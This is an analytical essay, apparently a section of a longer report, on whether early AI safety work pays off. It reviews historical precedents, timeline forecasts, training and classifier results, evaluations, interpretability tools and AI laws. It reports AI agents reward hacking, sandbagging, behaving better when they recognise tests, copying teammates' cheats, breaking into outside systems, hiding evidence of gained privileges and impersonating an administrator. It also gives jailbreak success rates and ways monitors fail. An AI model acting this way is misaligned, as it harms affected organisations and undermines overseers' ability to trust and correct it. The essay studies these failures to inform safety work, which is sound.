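In 1974 a committee of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One fear was that a common gut bacterium might become able to cause cancer. Everyone complied. In February 1975 an international conference at Asilomar, California, ended the moratorium and produced safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made these guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

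Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the dangers the conference addressed turned out to be close to non-existent, so it can't have averted them. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. The clearest benefit was a side effect, in that the conference forced newcomers from other fields to learn basic laboratory safety. They had been handling microbes in ways that shocked experienced scientists. The conference also plausibly kept the government from regulating the research, which could be good or bad.

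Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. They would probably have helped somewhat, though the weakened bacteria that scientists bred to die outside the laboratory were hardier than expected. She imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions would halve the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if it destroyed civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month. The same reasoning applies to an AI safeguard that makes an irreversible disaster less likely in any given month but never rules it out.

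A more basic weakness of Asilomar as evidence for premise 2 is that it wasn't early. It responded to experiments that scientists were ready to run, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled little discussion of dangers five or more years away. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's legacy as the model of scientists governing themselves. That model could be useful in AI, but Asilomar is poor evidence that anyone can prepare for a danger decades ahead.

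### Two treaties and an export ban

The Montreal Protocol is better evidence. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the protocol in 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the hole. The protocol originally required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs, but governments tightened it as the evidence improved, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. The evidence that the treaty made the difference is unusually strong, because scientists can measure the gases and simulate the atmosphere without the treaty. In one simulation by NASA researchers, about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. But the negotiators had advantages that AI policymakers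 lack, since a handful of companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes.

Efforts to prevent nuclear proliferation began after the bomb was built but before it had spread widely. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine countries have such weapons today. It's hard to say how much of the difference is due to the treaty. American security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build a bomb, and the countries most willing to sign may have been those that didn't want one.

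The American attempt to control encryption failed. For much of the 1990s, US companies could not freely export software with strong encryption, so many sold a weaker version abroad. Strong encryption spread anyway. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP had reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and online commerce depended on secure connections. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, but many websites continued to support the weak ciphers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force those sites to use them. Critics of early regulation fear this kind of outcome, in which a rule barely slows a technology and does lasting damage.

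The treaties dealt with physical products that needed specialised plants, whereas encryption is information that anyone can copy. AI resembles both. Training a frontier model takes many scarce chips in large data centres, which governments can find and count, but the finished model is a file that can be copied. Early controls are therefore more likely to work on training than on models that a company has already released.

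### The early record of AI safety research

AI safety research has been going on long enough to check whether some of its early work proved useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system from human judgements instead of a hand-written goal. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions were used as the reward for training the system. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards safe AI. Five years later it used the same approach to make its language models follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. The method also made the models much more useful, and so more attractive to build.

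The 2017 researchers worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and did not know that chatbots would be the main use for their method. The method carried over to chatbots because it only required that people could compare two pieces of behaviour. Their work shows that researchers can sometimes do useful safety work on systems whose design is still unknown.

MIRI's own research fared worse. The institute spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of idealised agents, hoping the results would apply to any form of advanced AI. In 2020 it announced that a separate set of projects, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and it later turned mainly to policy and public communication. Neither line of work has had much visible influence on how companies train language models. If most early projects end this way, Ord's discount for nearsightedness looks about right, but a single method used in most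 chatbots can make up for many failed projects.

### When the forecasts get shorter

Ord's 2014 advice assumed 25 to 35 years to prepare, and recent forecasts leave far less. Those forecasts have also mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems,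 in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Some forecasts were accurate, and others overestimated progress. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, though forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running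 at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

The same group has revised its dates repeatedly this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish forecaster had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

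Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. METR's range for the total speed-up was wide, from 1.3-fold to threefold, and the forecasters could not firmly explain why their model had been wrong. It would be unwise to plan only for the date given by a forecast that shifts by a year or so in three months, but just as unwise to plan as though 2027 were impossible.

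If the dates are even roughly right, Ord's reasons now favor specific technical work and specific rules, which he would have postponed in 2014. A field that would have grown 95-fold over 25 years grows only 1.44-fold in two, so recruitment loses most of its advantage. Research that needs a long series of stages may not finish in time. Nearsightedness also matters much less when the dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones.

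That conclusion depends on a date nobody knows. In *Broad Timelines*, a later essay, Ord argues that the evidence is too thin to pin the date down and that this uncertainty should shape the field's whole portfolio of work. A student who starts a four-year doctorate in AI safety now will finish around the end of 2030. If the November forecast is right, that is probably too late to influence the first superhuman AI researcher. If the forecast is ten years too early, the field would need those graduates and would have to start training them now.

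## Technical measures and their measured effects

Preparing early helps only if it produces measures that work. Premise 3 is that such measures exist, and its technical half concerns what engineers can do to a model or build around it. They can train it to behave as intended, block people who try to misuse it, test it, and try to understand what happens inside it. Researchers usually gauge a measure's effect by comparing how often something goes wrong with and without it.

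### Training models to behave as intended

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers, using either human judgements, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. But a model that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it, so training can teach models to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, so some alignment training has to undo what other training has taught.

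In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an attempt to train AI models not to act covertly. They defined a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, for example by lying to a supervisor. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about a written set of rules against such behaviour before acting. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

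That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, in situations the models had not met in training. It still leaves about 4,000 covert actions in every million such tasks. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because the researchers designed the tests to tempt the models, but some of the remaining failures were serious. The models' written reasoning also often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Models that believed they were being tested acted covertly less often, so the researchers could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

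Written reasoning is useful evidence because a model often writes its plan there before acting on it. In a March 2025 study, OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and about 60% when it could see only the actions. OpenAI then penalised the monitored model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning the intention but kept cheating, so the training would have appeared to work if judged only by what the model wrote.

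### Safeguards against misuse

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not reliably stop a user who keeps trying. Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block harmful ones. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. In Anthropic's automated tests, the system cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

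*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports on successors that take less compute to run. Anthropic paid people to look for ways to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

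| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers, which checked questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier that checks answers together with their questions | 226,000 | 2 | about 113,000 |
| A cheap first check, followed by a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

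The final version added a check on the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces that activity. This version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed less than one-fortieth of the computation of the system in the second row. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

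The improvement in the table depends on few events. At the earlier rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in the second system, so finding two could easily be luck. A more important weakness is who did the testing. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic has since built its own automated attacker. The company set itself the goal of matching or beating what all its bounty hunters together could find, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October 2026, by its own assessment.

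The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found a similar pattern. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

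A delay of several hours will stop only some people. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of AI models. According to figures in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, about three-quarters of them never succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on the most resistant model to 11.4% on the least resistant.

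A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. In Gray Swan's separate test of safeguards against biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. These estimates are rough, because Gray Swan draws its attacks from skilled contestants, so a novice would do worse, and a company can ban a user who keeps trying. An attacker who succeeds would also need far more than one harmful answer to build a working weapon.

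Classifiers protect a model only while the developer controls the computers it runs on. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifiers. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, UK AISI tested this on open protein models and found it effective and selective, but further training could sometimes restore what the filtering had removed.

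### Testing for dangerous capabilities and behaviour

A test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result, as several companies did in 2025 when they added safeguards against biological weapons.

Capability tests record whether a model completes tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. AISI has run them since November 2023. Computer Weekly reported that by late 2025 models completed about half of AISI's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier. One model had also completed a task that would require a person with up to ten years' experience.

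These scores can be too high or too low. The US standards agency NIST examined transcripts from a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the answer online instead of solving the task itself. A few such cases make a model look slightly more able than it is. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails, would be worse because a developer might then release the model without the safeguards it needs. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell sandbagging from ordinary failure.

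Behaviour tests record what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. Gray Swan's test of cheating, published in December 2026, puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

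In Gray Swan's test scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap suggests that capable models need not cheat often, and that how developers train them makes a large difference. It could also mean that some models are better at recognising the scenarios as tests, although Gray Swan keeps them private to keep them out of training data.

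A model's result on one test may be a poor guide to its result on another. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in an AISI study had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished benchmark from the research group Goodhart Labs, Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%.

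Testing one agent at a time can also miss how agents behave in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, so a low cheating rate in single-agent tests could be badly misleading.

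The tests carry risks of their own. Agents in a UK AISI cybersecurity test took sustained action against real people, and OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring agents as they worked. The institute resumed most testing around the start of October.

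### Models that recognise tests

A fall in measured misbehaviour can mean that a model behaves better, or that it has become better at recognising tests or hiding what it does.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of the tests it takes. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it does not. Testers will then measure

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

In real use the rate will be close to b, provided the model does not mistake real use for a test.

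An experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of how far apart a and b can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a researcher at Goodhart Labs, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation where it often cheated. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

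If those two rates held generally, and the model recognised nine tests in ten, testers would measure a cheating rate of 9.7% while the rate in real use was 34%. Training that only taught a model to recognise tests would then appear to cut cheating by 70%.

By the same formula, test awareness alone could have taken o3 from 13% to 0.4% in the OpenAI and Apollo study only if the trained model recognised at least 97% of the tests and behaved perfectly in all of those. That seems too high for a model from 2025, so the training probably changed the behaviour too. This argument would be harder to make about the newest models, because OpenAI has said that they can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

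*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best detector for each model ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper warns that a model can make this distinction internally while rarely putting it into words, so counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss it. However, a detector's success doesn't prove that the model uses the distinction, since the detector may be picking up differences in style.

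Developers can make tests more realistic and monitor models in real use. Monitoring avoids much of the problem for common faults such as cheating on code, but it is much less useful for a disaster that would happen once, because the first observation would come too late. Developers can also change a model's internal activity directly. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being tested to see whether the model would behave worse, and in some tests it did. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a case where a simple technique beat more complicated ones.

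### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output. For years the field's main goal was to explain networks completely. In 2025 Nanda's team moved away from that goal, towards problems where it could check whether its tools helped. Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes it partly to investigators' immediate need to understand why Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

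One of the newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, translates a model's activations into ordinary text. One model receives the activations h and writes a description. A second model sees only the description and produces ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Researchers train the pair to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The idea is that if the second model can rebuild the activations from the description, the description must contain real information about the original model's state.

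Anthropic uses such tools to examine models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the tools revealed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its work, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained computer privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The tools described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports both findings.

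Bazzani and Mossing ran their own experiments on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The description tool had drawn out knowledge that Qwen had but did not report when asked. In another experiment, they gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool it needed was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations at that point contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results of this experiment varied too much to compare versions of the description tool.

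The descriptions also contain false claims. Rewarding accuracy for a short period at the end of training reduced these considerably, but rewarding it throughout made the descriptions vague. Longer training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks even as its reconstructions improved. Part of the problem is that the first model could do well on the training goal without explaining anything, by repeating the text that produced the activations. An auditor would learn nothing new from that.

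Even a true description may not explain why a model acted as it did. For example, a tool may detect that a model registers a test without showing that this affected its behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite research in which several tools that produce such descriptions were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism.

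Researchers often evaluate these tools with auditing games. They train a model to have a secret, such as a hidden goal, and check whether an auditor finds it more often with the tool than without. They know the right answer because they implanted the secret. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a tool that finds implanted secrets may miss faults that arise naturally.

Finding nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence of safety. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that a tool detects such goals 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. An alarm would raise the probability from 20% to 60%, but the absence of an alarm would lower it only to about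 16%. To give reassurance, the tool would have to catch nearly all hidden goals, and nobody can measure its detection rate for goals they did not implant.

### Whether the results carry over to more capable systems

The evidence on misuse probably carries over best to more advanced AI, because the attackers are people and testers can recruit similar people. AISI's results also show that safeguards can get stronger while models become more capable. But attackers will have better AI tools too, and a successful attack does more damage when the model is more capable. In the terms used earlier, p can fall while L rises. A 3% break rate may be tolerable for a model that can only repeat textbook material but unacceptable for one that can design a new pathogen.

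Evidence about alignment may get worse as models improve. The jump in test awareness that peralice observed came between two successive versions of one model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the models it tests, AISI has tracked the properties that let people catch misbehaving agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

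Developers can learn from most failures of present models, but a system able to take over would have to behave well the first time it had a real opportunity to do so, and no test can reproduce that opportunity exactly. The fall from 13% to 0.4% is good evidence that training can change how a 2025 model behaves, but very weak evidence about a system that could outwit its testers. Henry reports that Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

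Nanda still thinks that making earlier systems safer would be enough to justify the investment. Those systems can do harm themselves, and developers may use them to help align their successors, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Under that plan, today's methods need to work only on models somewhat more capable than today's, which can then help develop methods for the next generation. This is more modest than aligning a superintelligence directly, but errors accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of aligning the next one properly, the chance of five successes in a row would be 77%. A model that had only learned to pass its tests would also be poorly suited to designing tests for its successor.

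## Laws, company commitments and outside evaluation

Technical safeguards reduce harm only if developers install them and keep them working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The governance half of premise 3 is that rules and promises can make developers more careful.

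A rule lowers risk in four steps. It gives the developer a duty, such as testing whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons. The developer discloses what it did, someone outside the company verifies the disclosure, and a failure has consequences, such as a fine or a blocked release. A rule that lacks one of these steps can still do some good, because some developers will keep their word without being checked, but the developers who most need a rule are the least likely to do that. Even full compliance lowers risk only if the duty itself makes people safer.

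### Voluntary commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had kept these promises, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a US government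 institute direct access to their models.

These scores depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons to keep details of their security private, so a zero may reflect only a lack of disclosure. Other scores were generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies made no models of that kind and passed automatically. Meta's work with two charities earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

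The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, against 45% for those in the second, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The commitments were vague, disclosure was patchy, and the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page successor, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding",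 but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The accord at least mentions verification, which the 2023 commitments lacked, but a company that breaks it faces only embarrassment.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said it was honouring the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged more on September 12, when he said evaluators would have the same access as employees. The accord may have helped to bring the assessors in, but it also gave OpenAI a lower standard to cite than Altman's earlier pledge.

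### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than the White House pledges, but each company writes its own duties and can rewrite them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, from 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes are what one would expect if competition limits how careful a developer can be.

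Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed Anthropic's revision among recent conduct that he thought was hard to reconcile with the company's public warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Dario Amodei's reply. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility and says that Anthropic's costly safety decisions far outweigh the items on Calvin's list.

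Flexibility is useful when the technology changes every few months. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company will most want to revise the promise. The best argument for the change is that Anthropic would probably have broken the old promise under pressure anyway. The new version also introduced regular risk reports, which outsiders can examine.

### The European and state laws

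Laws can supply the consequences that voluntary schemes lack. Three of them apply to frontier developers or soon will.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers as in California |
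| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Similar to California's |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

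On paper, the EU has the most complete chain from scrutiny to enforcement. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. But it has had these powers for only four months, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. There is almost no evidence yet on whether enforcement works.

Under California's law, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which matters because employees can see things that no regulator can. Its weakness is that the company still chooses what the framework contains. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on how it uses models internally. If so,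 the state can enforce only the weaker document.

The fines differ by far more than the duties do. A company that cares only about money will comply if

q × F > c,

where q is the chance that a regulator catches a violation, F is the fine and c is the cost of complying. With an even chance of detection, California's maximum makes it worth spending up to $500,000 to avoid one violation, which might not pay a senior AI researcher for a year. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, and the same calculation gives $750 million. Companies also care about lawsuits, customers and their reputation, so the California law probably has more effect than this suggests. But its fine alone would not deter a large developer.

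A common objection is that such laws lag behind the technology. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and its draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, and the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until more than five years after the proposal. The thresholds in the table could also become outdated quickly. They are based on the amount of computation used in training, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less.

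Lawmakers have partly addressed this by putting the details in documents that are easier to change. The Commission can adjust its threshold, or designate a model that falls below it, without a new law. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The state lets companies write their own frameworks for the same reason. This flexibility leaves more to the companies' discretion, but stricter rules would go out of date sooner.

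### Incident reporting

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

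Three months is far beyond any deadline in the table, but California's law probably would not have required a report at all. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. An agent that enters a government database and injures nobody probably fits none of these. Even a report filed on time would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Australian government might not have heard about it. The EU's code of practice is broader and covers serious cyberattacks, but those reports go to EU authorities.

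This gap matters because minor incidents are the most useful ones to report. Aviation authorities collect near misses to correct a fault before it kills anyone. Garfinkel's 2018 case for gradual progress also relied on people seeing small failures first.

Another delay, after the Medicare case, involved OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. In May, one agent imitated the administrator's username by replacing a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the agents' activity for many months before it became public.

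A company can also fail to report an incident because it has not noticed it. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

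A 15-day deadline would not have helped with the January incident, because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident. An incident rule therefore also needs to require developers to look for incidents. The episode is also among the clearest evidence that outside scrutiny changes what a developer does. Anthropic found the incident because it had to gather those transcripts for METR, before METR had read any of them.

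### Government testing institutes

Government institutes can provide the verification that companies' own reports lack. In April 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the institute considered the most capable model in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own tests confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly check the final version before release.

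Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) accepts that the corrected safeguards may have been sound. It objects that the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were, and that companies have no obligation to act on the institute's findings. Both objections would also apply to Anthropic or any other developer.

Even so, the test found a serious flaw that OpenAI then tried to repair, although the institute had no power to compel anything. Companies have commercial reasons to cooperate, since a free test by leading experts can save them from a public failure. Those reasons are weakest when a test might delay an important release, so a final check is the part of the process that most needs a legal requirement.

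### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The fullest public example of outside evaluation concerns Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published in August 2026. The company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate by arguing that the company's models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. The report also lists reasons why it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

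In October three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing its comments.

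Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

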